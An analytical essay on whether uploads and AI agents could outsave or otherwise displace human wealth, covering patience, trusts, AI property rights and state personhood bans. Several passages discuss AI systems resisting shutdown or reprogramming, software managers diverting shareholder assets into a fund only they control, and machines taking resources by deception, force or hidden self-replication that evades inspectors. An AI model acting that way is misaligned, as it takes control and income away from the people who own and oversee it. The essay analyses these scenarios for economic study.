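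The theorem also fails under some changes to its assumptions. When households decide once per period instead of continuously, the most patient one need not end up with everything. Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Ramsey equilibrium*, construct a case in which the most patient household repeatedly has no capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let new people keep arriving with no assets, much as debt-financed copies would. In some cases the most patient still own everything, but in others less patient people keep some capital, and public debt or a tax on wages can move an economy from the first outcome to the second.

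Death can also prevent total concentration. In a model by Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), some owners die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random, so no family stays the thriftiest forever. Uploads could avoid this random change in patience between generations, because a copy starts out as patient as its original.

### Lineages that copy too little or too much

In Hanson's version of the argument, uploads can buy more copies of themselves, so whatever makes a lineage's wealth grow faster also lets it become more common, even if no one saves deliberately. In 1994 Hanson expected selection to favour values that give a lineage of copies the highest long-run financial return, counting new copies, training and leisure as investments.

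In the contract lawyer example, a lineage can lose by copying itself too little. At a wage of $8,000, a $10,000 machine earns $5,000 a year after running costs, a 50% return, while lending pays 20%. A lineage unwilling to copy itself earns only 20%. Once the wage falls to the $5,000 floor, copying pays no more than lending, so that lineage is no longer at a disadvantage. A lineage that copies past that point earns less than it would by lending, so its wealth grows more slowly than that of a lineage that stopped at the floor. Biological humans can't copy themselves at all, but on these figures that puts them at a disadvantage only while wages are above the floor.

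Selection would also work against what Hanson called "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't raise long-term productivity enough to cover its cost. If one lineage spends an extra 1% of its wealth each year on paintings that don't help it work, after 70 years it will have half the wealth of an otherwise identical lineage. Comforts that keep a worker productive would survive, so Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. He also expected them to become more casual about death, because an upload that sees the death of a failed copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party can take profitable gambles that others refuse.

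Biology offers a reason to expect copies to be more patient than people. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, asked what interest rate would prevail if evolution had shaped human patience. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so in the simplest version of the reasoning, a parent should give up one unit of resources now only if the child gains at least two a generation later. That implies an interest rate of ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. A copy inherits everything, so the factor of two disappears.

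However, Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, showed that the 2% figure does not follow. Rogers's mathematical form doesn't produce evolutionarily stable behaviour, and his result relies on a kind of transfer between generations that need not occur. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* argued instead that people save little for their future selves because those selves will be old, which would be just as true in a species that reproduced asexually. On this view, uploads would still seem more patient than humans because their hardware can be replaced, though Hanson expects even their minds to grow inflexible after a subjective century or two.

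Uploads that can copy themselves quickly could look impatient, even if they consume little, because they would require high returns on other investments. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* finds that in a single-sex model, transfers between generations produce an interest rate equal to population growth. By that result, a lineage that can grow by 45% a year should turn down an investment that returns 20% and buy more copies instead, which are also assets. The lineage's share of wealth depends on how much it consumes, and a high required return doesn't show that.

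Danger also makes people impatient. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children but can't hedge against human extinction, so extinction risk always belongs in the discount rate. The risk of a catastrophe that would destroy both humans and digital minds raises both groups' discount rates by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. A risk to humans alone would widen the gap, because humans would have more reason to spend their money while they could.

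### When markets fail to select

Who keeps their wealth depends on beliefs as well as patience. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) examines which consumers survive in the long run and which see their consumption shrink to nothing. In Pareto optimal economies, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, survival depends entirely on discount rates and beliefs. Suppose an upload discounts at 0.5%, but its mistaken forecasts reduce its growth by two percentage points a year. It will lose out to a human who discounts at 2% and forecasts accurately.

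Complete markets, where people can trade a contract on every possible future event, guarantee this kind of efficiency. Blume and Easley show that selection can fail when markets are incomplete, because other features of people's preferences start to matter. For example, an owner who can't insure against confiscation may, out of fear, save more than a more patient neighbour. An upload economy would probably lack many markets. Families of copies might refuse to sell shares in themselves, and courts might not enforce some contracts over a mind's future labour.

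The theorem also requires total output to stay within bounds. If the economy keeps growing, it matters how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, θ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who tire of extra wealth sooner. An owner without wages then has:

growth rate of wealth = (r − ρ) ÷ θ

At a 25% return, a digital mind with a discount rate of 0.5% and a θ of 2 grows its wealth by about 12% a year. A human with a discount rate of 2% and a θ of 1 grows theirs by 23%. The digital mind is more patient, but it saves less because its higher θ gives it less reason to save when it expects to be richer later. The Ramsey–Becker ranking therefore carries over to a growing economy only if the two groups have a similar θ.

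### Fast minds and slow money

Hanson observed in 1994 that interest rates would seem much smaller to an upload that runs faster than a human, which would make investing less attractive to it.

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. If it discounts the future at 1% per subjective year, its discount rate is 10 per calendar year. With logarithmic utility, it also spends its wealth at that rate. An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of about 8.3 a year. If the upload's investments grow at that pace, its fortune halves every five calendar months, because in each subjective year it spends 1% of its wealth and earns only 0.83%.

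A biological human who spends 2% of their wealth per calendar year keeps almost the whole return. The gap in growth rates is now nearly 10 a year in favour of humans. Humans who started with 1% of all wealth would own half of it within six months. To out-save that human, the upload would have to discount its future by less than 0.002% per subjective year, which means caring at least half as much about its life 35,000 subjective years from now as about its life today.

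Hanson thought market interest rates might rise with the speed of the uploads who dominate the economy, provided that faster uploads could also grow wealth faster. Slower people would then be much more tempted to save. In the logarithmic case, they would gain share even without changing their spending habits.

Such impatient uploads could quickly lose their share of wealth to more patient ones. Suppose two lineages run at 1,000 times human speed, one discounting at 1% per subjective year and the other at 0.1%. They spend at rates of 1,000% and 100% of their current wealth per calendar year. If the more patient lineage starts with a millionth of their combined wealth, it has half of it after about 18 months. Selection for patience in humans is far slower. Stefanski and Trew (2019) propose that patience has spread because patient people have more children and pass the trait on, and use this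 to explain a fall in interest rates over millennia.

But even the winning lineage spends at a rate of 1 per calendar year, compared with 0.02 for the human. Selection would have to go much further to close that gap, and perhaps nobody whose brain is scanned has preferences that extreme. Selection would also run out of candidates if every upload were copied from a few dozen people with ordinary attitudes to money.

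An easier solution for upload families is to let slow members manage the money. Hanson suggests in his blog post *Long Views Are Coming* that slower uploads could control long-term choices, since they would take longer views. An upload that discounts the future at 1% per subjective year discounts it at only 0.1% per calendar year when run at a tenth of human speed. A stored backup spends nothing. The fast members could live on their wages while a slow trustee managed the family's savings, and nobody's values would have to change. The human advantage in slowness might last only until upload families learned to write contracts that set this up.

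However, with equal returns and no wages left to save, digital minds' wealth can outgrow human wealth by at most the human spending rate, because nobody can spend less than nothing. If humans spend 2% of their wealth a year, digital minds starting with 1% of all wealth would need at least 230 years to reach parity. An economy that doubled every month would double about 2,760 times in that period, which is physically absurd. Over ten years of monthly doubling, the human share would fall only from 99% to 98.8%. Superior thrift could therefore marginalize humans over centuries of moderate growth, but it would have little effect during the short, rapid boom that Hanson predicts.

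That conclusion relies heavily on logarithmic utility. At a return of 8.3 a year, a human with a θ of 2 would plan to spend half of that return, and against digital minds with a θ of 1, the human share would fall from 99% to half in little more than a year. A person with $1 million would have to start by spending about $4 million a year and then raise that rate sixtyfold every year, which is hard to picture anyone managing. If biological humans ran out of things to buy, their share would depend on whether they gave the unspent wealth away or left it to compound.

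### Trusts, heirs and children

Humans don't all have to become patient to keep a large share of wealth, because selection also works among human fortunes. In the slower economy described earlier, most humans spend 2% and digital minds spend 0.5%. If 1% of human wealth starts out in trusts that also spend 0.5%, the trusts keep pace with the digital minds' wealth while the rest of human wealth shrinks as a share of the total. The human share then tends towards just under half instead of zero. If a tenth of human wealth starts out in such trusts, the human share tends towards 91%.

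But the trusts must stay patient. If 1% of their assets passes each year to people who spend like everyone else, their assets grow one percentage point a year more slowly than the digital minds' wealth, and the human share still tends to zero.

Long-lived human groups have a discouraging record of saving. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why nations, religions and cities don't save more, given that returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth. Perhaps genes still govern how people value the future, or groups have learned not to accumulate money that their own agents could steal or waste. Hanson leans towards the view that cultures have found reliable ways to plan for the long term in only a few areas, such as winning converts.

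He also doubts that longer lifespans would help much, since "even immortals can prioritize the short run". Longer lives would at least reduce how often a fortune passes to an heir of unknown patience. Each such inheritance is dangerous, because a family that splurges its fortune may not be able to rebuild it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that in a fully automated economy such a family could essentially never recover, because no one could earn the money back by working.

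The law has often limited how long families can keep heirs from spending their inheritance. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, which kept land in a family by stopping heirs from selling it. The traditional common-law rule against perpetuities in effect ends most private family trusts about 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began, which usually allows about a century. If an heir then spends half the fund, the loss averages 0.7% a year over the century, which is more than the digital minds spend in total. Some American states, including South Dakota, now let trusts last forever. Even the traditional rule might stop limiting trusts if a court let an upload, which might never die, serve as the person whose death starts the 21 years.

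Charitable foundations can last indefinitely, but US law generally makes them spend at least 5% of their assets a year. *Capital in the 22nd Century* calls this minimum close to meaningless if returns are many times higher. A foundation would still grow at such returns, but its share of wealth would suffer just as much as at lower ones. If both earn the same return, a foundation that spends 5% a year halves in size relative to a digital mind that spends 0.5% about every 15 years. The essay also considers imposing a minimum spending rate on individuals to limit inequality. Applying such a rule to digital minds would protect the human share by making those minds spend more.

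A family that cuts its annual spending from 2% to 0.5% of its wealth must at first live on a quarter of its former budget. Its wealth then grows 1.5 percentage points faster each year, but its spending takes about 92 years to catch up with what it would otherwise have been. Almost everyone who agrees to the plan will die before then, and each new generation will have a reason to abandon it.

A machine trustee might hold them to it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* suggests that AI agents may be much easier to commit to a fixed policy than people are. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson considers releasing some organizations from tight human control so that selection can reward those that plan well for the long run, though he is wary of creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people. Releasing them could also fail to preserve the human share of wealth, since a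 fund that no human can ever draw on belongs to humans in name only.

Having more children lowers wealth per head, but it lowers the human share only if it raises the spending rate, for instance because each heir needs a fixed amount to live on. *Capital in the 22nd Century* concludes that once most income comes from capital, wealth will go to the most patient savers rather than to the families with the most children. It predicts the reverse if governments cap the ratio between the highest income and the median, because a family's share would then depend on its size. This prediction is about human families, but if the law counted every upload as a person, the same cap would favour whoever could make the most copies.

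## Owned robots and freed robots

Digital minds can outsave biological humans only if they can have savings of their own. As long as humans own the robots, whatever the robots earn belongs to humans, so the human share of wealth starts to fall only when some robots can keep what they earn.

Ownership usually combines title, the right to income and effective control. Title is the legal right to a thing, including the right to sell it. The right to income entitles its holder to what the thing earns. Effective control is the practical ability to decide what the thing does and where its money goes. Someone who owns a hammer has all three, but with robots, different parties can hold them.

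Freeing a robot means at least that nobody else can claim its labour. How much its owner loses depends on wages. The machine in the contract lawyer example costs $10,000 to buy and $3,000 a year to run, and the return on capital is 20%. If it runs an artificial agent that earns $8,000 a year, someone who owns both collects $5,000 a year, so the pair is worth $25,000, of which $10,000 is the hardware and $15,000 is the right to the agent's labour. If a court frees the agent but leaves the hardware with its owner, the owner still gets $2,000 a year in rent and the agent has $3,000 a year to save. At a wage of $5,000, the agent earns only enough to cover running costs and rent, so freeing it costs the owner nothing and leaves the agent nothing to save.

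Emancipation would therefore matter most while capable agents are scarce, and even then its effect would be gradual. If the freed agent can't sell itself, the $15,000 no longer counts as an asset, just as a person's future wages don't count as property. The human share of wealth doesn't change immediately and falls only as the agent saves.

### Four test cases

| Case | Title | Income | Control |
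|---|---|---|---|
| Leased robot | The leasing company | Rent to the leasing company, the rest to the customer | The customer, within the lease |
| Company run wholly by software | The company, which shareholders own | Shareholders, if the software pays dividends | The software |
| Agent whose owner has renounced it | Nobody, until someone claims it | Accounts the agent can draw on | The agent, while it can pay for hosting |
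| Upload of a living person | Unsettled | Unsettled | The upload, and whoever runs its computer |

A lease separates ownership from control without taking wealth from humans. If a warehouse rents a robot, the leasing company gets the rent and the warehouse benefits from the work. As long as humans own both businesses, the robot might decide where every box goes and still add only to human wealth. But if a freed robot owned the leasing company, the rent would be machine income, even if a human gave the leased robot all its orders.

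Software could run a company, but American law doesn't yet let it do so openly. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that a corporation's directors must be natural persons in Delaware and the other American jurisdictions. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new form of company, the "A-corp", that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and sue or be sued. Its human owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and the manager could issue more limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend up to $100. Only actions signed with these credentials would count as the company's. The A-corp's main purpose is to solve a liability problem. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a victim may not know which one to sue, but the company would persist and have assets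 to lose.

Formally, everything an A-corp earns belongs to its human owners. Arbel and colleagues point out that an owner could take all the assets as dividends and wind up the company. But they think the owner of a successful A-corp might choose to pay its AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals.

Such payments could reduce the human share much faster than a difference in thrift. Suppose a company's assets earn 25% a year, and its software managers move 5% of the shareholders' assets each year into a fund that only they control. The fund also earns 25%. If the shareholders start with assets of 1 and spend nothing, then after t years:

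shareholders' assets = e^(0.20 × t)

managers' fund = e^(0.25 × t) − e^(0.20 × t)

shareholders' share = e^(−0.05 × t)

The shareholders' share halves every 14 years. In the earlier example with the same five-point gap in growth, the human share took 92 years to fall from 99% to 50%. Here it falls to 1% in that time, because the shareholders keep adding to the other side's savings. If they still hold legal title to the fund, the human share would be 100% in official statistics throughout. The outcome depends on whether the shareholders can still, in practice, dismiss the managers and take the money back.

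### Agents that nobody owns

An owner might also give up ownership on purpose. Fagan describes a scenario from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which someone programs an AI to serve them and then renounces ownership to avoid paying tax on its income. Cowen also considered AIs that create further AIs without instructions, and suggested that nobody would own the new ones. An agent like this could collect payments, buy computing time and invest in improving itself. Cowen thought it was a bad idea to leave such agents untaxed, because they could undercut taxed ones.

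An ownerless agent doesn't own itself, so it is not yet a freed robot. A wild deer has no owner either, but a hunter may catch and keep it. Fagan would apply similar rules to software. If someone can trace an agent to its creator, the creator should own it and whatever it produces, much as the owner of a cow owns her calf. The same would hold if the agent ran on a server that only one person or firm used. If nobody can trace an agent running on a large cloud service, it should go to the first party that gains access to its decrypted code and takes custody. Where that would cost more than the agent is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty. Under these rules, humans would regain ownership of ownerless agents, provided that someone could catch them.

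An existing legal form, the limited liability company, comes closer to self-ownership. A person could set one up, sign an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. The company would then hold property without a human owner. Fagan, drawing on work by the law professor Shawn Bayern, finds this possibly workable but legally uncertain. A model statute dissolves such a company after 90 days without members, though Fagan thinks the operating agreement can override that rule. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. If courts accepted a long period, an artificial agent could control a fortune without any legislature granting it rights.

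### An upload and its original

Uploads raise a different problem, because they may remember owning things. Suppose a woman has her brain scanned and survives. She and her upload both remember opening the same bank account. If a court treats the upload as a recording, she keeps everything. If it treats the upload as a new person, the upload starts with nothing unless she gives it something. If it decides that both are her, either could empty the account. She could promise before the scan to divide the money a certain way, but a court would have to accept that her promise binds the upload.

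Control is also complicated, since the upload may choose its own work while the operator of its computer can pause or copy it. When a woman worth $10 million uploads, her money becomes digital wealth only if courts accept the upload as its owner. If the scan kills her and they don't, her heirs inherit the money and it stays with biological humans.

### Resources without title

Economic models usually treat people and machines differently. People consume, supply labour and have preferences, whereas machines absorb investment, supply capital services and behave as their technology dictates. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both in the same way. Each is an entity that absorbs resources to maintain, improve or multiply itself, supplies something useful to production, and behaves in a way that economists can describe with preferences. In this framework,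 electricity does for a server what food does for a worker. A simplified version is:

Y = F(Aʰ × Lʰ, Aᵐ × Lᵐ, T)

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y

Y is total output. Lʰ and Lᵐ are the labour of humans and machines, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivity, and T is something whose supply can't grow, such as land. Xʰ and Xᵐ are the resources that humans and machines absorb, which add up to Y.

Korinek deliberately left owners out of these equations and asked how machines might come to command more of the output. Within property law, they could start with an endowment and accumulate more through higher productivity or greater patience. They could also gain resources outside the law, by outwitting people or by force. His example is the computer virus, which uses computing power without permission.

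He also concluded that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". In the equations, this means setting human labour and human absorption to zero and checking whether the machines can still support themselves. If each machine uses up three units of parts and energy a year and produces eight, the other five can go into building more machines until some resource runs short. Machines that buy parts from other machines are customers too, which answers the common objection that businesses would collapse if nobody earned wages to buy their products. Humans therefore can't rely on being needed as workers or shoppers to guarantee them a share of the output, although the fact that such an economy is possible doesn't make it likely.

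Korinek thought that something like this might already be happening. According to the Darden School of Business, where he taught, he regarded firms such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible artificial agents of the time, and pointed to the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. But shareholders own those server farms, so the spending added to human wealth. In the school's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek replies that people who see machines only as objects they own overlook how far algorithms already shape what people think and like. That is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that machines are diverting resources from their owners. His framework is more useful as a reminder that owners benefit only if the income eventually reaches them. If a firm reinvests every dollar and nobody can make it stop, its shareholders own growing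 wealth that they can never use.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarizes a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023) in which something similar happens to a whole economy. AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself, and some "mutant" machines tend to copy themselves faster than one for one. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish mutants from useful machines, prices stop guiding resources to where people want them. The mutants spread in every stable equilibrium, until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. The first welfare theorem states the ideal conditions, including well-informed buyers and sellers, under which markets avoid such waste.

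A simplified calculation shows how a small difference could have this effect. Suppose an ordinary machine makes one replacement before it wears out, and a mutant makes 1.05 on average. If one machine in a million starts out as a mutant, mutants make up half the population after about 283 generations, or 24 years at one generation a month. The mutants don't need to own or want anything for this to happen. Inspectors could stop the spread by catching and scrapping 5% of the mutants in each generation, since 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than one. But harder-to-detect mutants would survive more often, so detection would keep getting harder. The result is worse in Ely and Szentes's model, where the mutants take over unless they can be told apart from ordinary machines perfectly.

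### Why let machines own property?

So far machines have gained resources through loopholes or defects. Some writers think that people should give them property rights on purpose.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights would make humans safer. AI systems are now the property of the companies that make them. If a company discovers that a system's goals only partly match its own, it has every reason to switch the system off or reprogram it. A capable system has equally good reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving its goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

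Trade might make both sides less likely to attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each side gets 6 if both hold back and 3 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 3. But if the prospect of years of trade adds 8 to the value of mutual restraint, each side gets 14 when both hold back, which is more than the 10 from a surprise attack. Some danger remains, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, which gets it 3 instead of 0.

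Trade of this kind requires AIs to be able to make enforceable contracts, keep what they earn and sue if someone harms them. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would not be enough alone, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI improved and because it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. They think political rights are probably unnecessary. They also see property as a way to control AIs, because a fine can't deter an agent that owns nothing and expects to be switched off anyway.

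Their second argument, summarized in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, is about economic growth. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent things, because someone else takes the gains. Their owners may also keep them from the jobs where they would be most useful. For example, OpenAI would be unlikely to let its best models do research for its competitor Anthropic. And unfree workers can't be bound by contracts of their own or made to pay for the damage they do. As evidence, Windfall Trust cites research by Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that abolishing Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%.

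How far this evidence applies to AI depends on whether artificial agents have purposes of their own, as serfs did. An AI's developers choose its training, and Moravec expected robot makers to build machines that enjoyed their servitude. Such a robot would have no reason to slack off. Windfall Trust answers that every leading AI system is misaligned to some degree, meaning that it sometimes pursues goals people don't want. But a system with unwanted goals wouldn't necessarily work harder for pay, and the serfdom figures can't show that it would. The argument about misplaced talent is also open to challenge, because owners could direct their agents to valuable work without freeing them, by leasing them to the highest bidder.

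Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell to AIs for a long time, even if AIs become better at every job, because an AI whose time is extremely valuable might pay a person to do a less valuable task. Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, does not rely on this assumption in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He says humans might do no useful work and live entirely off what they own, which could include land, data centres, companies that make AIs and anything else except the AIs themselves. He thinks that AIs with wealth of their own would not want to endanger the property system by robbing humans.

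Assadi would give property rights only to AIs with fairly consistent goals across many contexts, which in his view excludes systems such as Claude Opus 4.5. Those that qualified could refuse work, demand wages and own whatever a person can own. He also says a right to wages would give companies a commercial reason to align their AIs with human wishes. A firm could presumably save on wages by building an agent that wants to do the job anyway. If most developers succeeded in this, AIs might ask for little pay and so accumulate little wealth despite having full property rights, which could limit the effect on humans' share.

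### Reasoning backwards from the loss

Critics of these proposals argue by backward induction, which means working out the last step of a process first and using it to choose the earlier ones. If people give agents some rights, developers can soon create enormous numbers of agents that have them. Those agents would press for more rights, perhaps including the vote, and people who care about justice might support them. In a world with limited resources, humans would lose most of their wealth and influence. The critics conclude that anyone who can foresee this should refuse to grant even the first right, and perhaps should not build such agents at all.

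Supporters reply that humans could still grow richer, because population growth brings new ideas and larger markets, which usually benefit existing people, especially those who own capital. Windfall Trust gives an example in which AIs end up consuming half of all resources. If freeing them makes the economy grow faster, it will eventually be more than twice as large as it would have been otherwise, and humans will be better off with half of it.

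That example assumes that the human share stays at a half, but it could keep falling. Suppose that without AI rights all wealth belongs to humans and grows at 20% a year. With AI rights, humans lose half their wealth at the start, after which their wealth grows at 22% a year and the AIs' wealth at 25%. After about 35 years, humans become richer than they would have been without AI rights, though their share has fallen to 26%. But if their wealth grew at only 19%, they would never catch up, no matter how large the economy became. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, because the size of the growth benefit is a guess.

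The critics' step from owning property to voting is also weak, because corporations have owned property for centuries without voting in elections. Arbel and colleagues argue that humans could use their own votes to tax AI-run companies, bar them from critical sectors and redistribute the proceeds. They suggest that such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, since AIs may not value leisure. Critics might answer that wealthy corporations influence laws without voting, and that a shrinking human minority would find it increasingly hard to keep its protections.

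Supporters have proposed limits on how many agents anyone may create. They also argue that scarcity would slow growth in the number of agents, because each new agent must pay for the resources it uses, and these become more expensive as they run short. Critics doubt that prices would be enough, since whoever creates an agent can profit from it while others bear most of the long-run cost. Another reply is that the backward induction argument would also justify denying property to uploads of human beings, which raises the question of whether people may treat minds so differently.

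The cost described in the backward argument is real, but refusing to grant rights wouldn't necessarily prevent it. In the example of the software managers' fund, humans kept full legal title while their effective share fell to 1%. To protect their share, humans would also need to keep control of the companies that AIs run and actually collect the income from them.

### The law in 2026

As of late June 2026, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah already had laws ruling out legal personhood for AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho acted first, in 2022, with H.B. 720, which reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings, as Fox News reports, while Utah's H.B. 249, from 2024, forbids courts and government bodies to recognize nonhuman entities as legal persons. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood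 amid growing fight* describes North Dakota's 2023 law in similar terms.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Idaho's law excludes animals and features of the environment from personhood, as well as AI, and that Utah's adds plants and weather. Tammy Nichols, then an Idaho representative, explained that "[w]e don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". Elsewhere, legislators have worried more about blame. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, argues in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies must not be able to shift responsibility for a car crash onto their software. The state's House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

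An AI that can't be a legal person can't hold title in its own name, so these laws block the most direct way for an AI to own itself. But companies remain legal persons, and software may still run a company in practice. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent that too, by barring AIs from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company and from owning or controlling property. Any assets that an AI generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill would also void any attempt to hold an AI itself liable. It was in a House committee as of April 2026, according to LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June, along with bills in Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington. Missouri's House has considered a similar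 measure, *HB 1746*, which would define "person" to exclude every AI system.

Ohio's bill and the A-corp proposal address the same concern about liability in nearly opposite ways. Arbel and colleagues want AIs to manage assets that a court can seize, whereas the bill would keep both assets and liability with humans. An A-corp could not operate under the bill because its AI managers control property. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize companies whose members govern them through a "consensus algorithm", and Arbel and colleagues consider the A-corp a modest step beyond that. Businesses can choose where to register, so a ban in one state might mainly send AI-run companies to another.

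Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, points out that none of these bans has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. He proposes that such a ban should expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that they should have to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies reports a major change in the science. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

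If a law like Ohio's bill applied everywhere and courts enforced it, artificial agents could never own anything and the human share would stay at 100%. The same law might prevent uploads from owning anything, because the bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions by computational methods, and a working model of a brain does that. A lawyer who uploaded herself could argue that she was still a natural person, but if she lost, her savings would belong to whoever was responsible for running her computer.

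## Whether human investors could keep up with a changing economy

Even if the law lets digital minds own property, biological humans start out with nearly all of it, and they might keep their share by indexing. Index investors hold a fixed fraction of every asset, including new firms from the day they begin, so they don't have to guess which industries will grow. If humans held 99% of every new firm as well as every old one, they would own 99% of the economy after any number of doublings, less whatever they spent. But founders who expect to get rich may not want to sell 99% of their firms.

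### What happened to the landowners

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in almost every European country and usually ran the government. Within a century or two, this aristocracy was a minor force in most of the countries that industrialized, including some where nobody took its land. This happened even though industry needed enormous investments in factories, canals and railways, which should have strongly favored people who already had capital.

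Part of the explanation is that capital changed form. For centuries it had mostly been farmland, whose yield was well known and hard to raise by much. A factory was riskier but could earn far more, and its owner could use the profits to build a second one. Some people who began with a loan and a single mill became richer than families who owned whole valleys.

The landowners also couldn't charge the newcomers the full amount the land was worth to them as newcomers. Suppose a riverside field earns £100 a year as pasture but would earn a mill owner £1,000. The landlord doesn't know how much a mill would earn, and another landlord across the river will let a similar field for £150, so the mill owner pays £150 and keeps £850. If the landlord knew the field's value to the mill owner and had no competitors, he could charge nearly £1,000. He can charge a tenant farmer almost everything the field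 earns, because he knows what it will yield and plenty of other farmers want it. Mill owners were in a stronger position than farmers because far fewer people could run a mill than had riverside land to let.

Buying shares in the mills would have solved the problem, but many early industrial firms funded their growth from their own profits and did not need aristocrats' money. Modern finance has only partly changed this. An ordinary index fund holds large listed companies, which are mostly incumbents. A pension fund can invest in start-ups through a venture capital fund, but each intermediary takes a fee and the founders keep a good part of the company.

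A reader commenting on *Capital in the 22nd Century* expects the same thing to happen with AI, with the human share of capital falling to roughly zero. The reader argues that a rapid transition creates new forms of capital that outsiders know too little about to index efficiently, and that this time the insiders would be machines.

### Working out the leak

The argument needs only a small leak, provided that it recurs. Let W be total wealth and h the human share. While the economy doubles, it adds W of new wealth. Say that machine founders keep 5% of the addition and existing owners receive the rest in proportion to what they already hold. Then:

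human wealth after one doubling = h × W + 0.95 × h × W = 1.95 × h × W

human share after one doubling = (1.95 × h × W) ÷ (2 × W) = 0.975 × h

The share falls by 2.5% of its current value each time the economy doubles, so it halves after about 27 doublings. That takes about 411 years if the economy doubles every 15 years, and just over two years if it doubles every month.

Leakage can therefore matter even in a short boom, unlike the gap in thrift, which hardly does. Over two years of monthly doubling, a 5% leak would cut the human share from 99% to 54%.

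| Leak in each doubling | Doublings until the human share halves | Doublings until it falls from 100% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 919 |
| 5% | 27 | 182 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 44 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 16 |

The last column shows that a small leak can't marginalize anyone in a physically possible economy, because it would take 182 doublings, which would multiply total wealth by a 55-digit number. A leak of 50% would marginalize humans in 16 doublings, during which the economy grows about 65,000-fold and human wealth about 660-fold. That is the "rich but marginalized" outcome on a believable scale. The aristocracy argument therefore needs machine founders to take roughly a fifth or a half of all new wealth, and it isn't enough that incumbents get less than 100%.

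Newcomers may well take that much in today's economy, but today's newcomers are people. If x is the leak and humans found some of the new firms, keeping a fraction p of what leaks to founders, the rule becomes:

new human share = (1 − x ÷ 2) × h + (x ÷ 2) × p

If this repeats often enough, the human share of all wealth tends to p, whatever it was at the start. For example, if humans collect 20% of founders' gains, their share tends to 20%. The size of the leak determines only how quickly it gets there. The long-run share therefore depends on who founds the new firms and, if machines found them, who owns the machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century* assumes that the entrepreneurs of an automated economy will themselves be "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". On that assumption p is 100%, and the leak only moves money from some humans to others.

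Many noble heirs are still very rich, which is one objection to the aristocracy argument, but the ones who come to mind are mostly British peers, who were always a small group. England had 168 and Scotland 154 when the two countries united in 1707. Europe as a whole had perhaps three or four million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2% of its population, and few of their descendants can live on rents from the family land. Many lost their estates to revolutions and land reforms rather than to bad investments, though, so the decline of the whole class overstates how badly they invested. Even the heirs who are still rich support the argument more than the objection, because a minor heir with a country house and modern medicine may live better than a powerful ancestor did while owning a far smaller share of national wealth.

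### Copying the winner's strategy

A duke in 1780 couldn't easily have become a cotton manufacturer, because he didn't know how and the people who did were working for themselves. Human investors might have skilled workers devoted to enriching them. If the duke had owned a tenth of England's capital, and a tenth of its engineers and mill managers had been devoted to enriching him, he would probably have kept that share.

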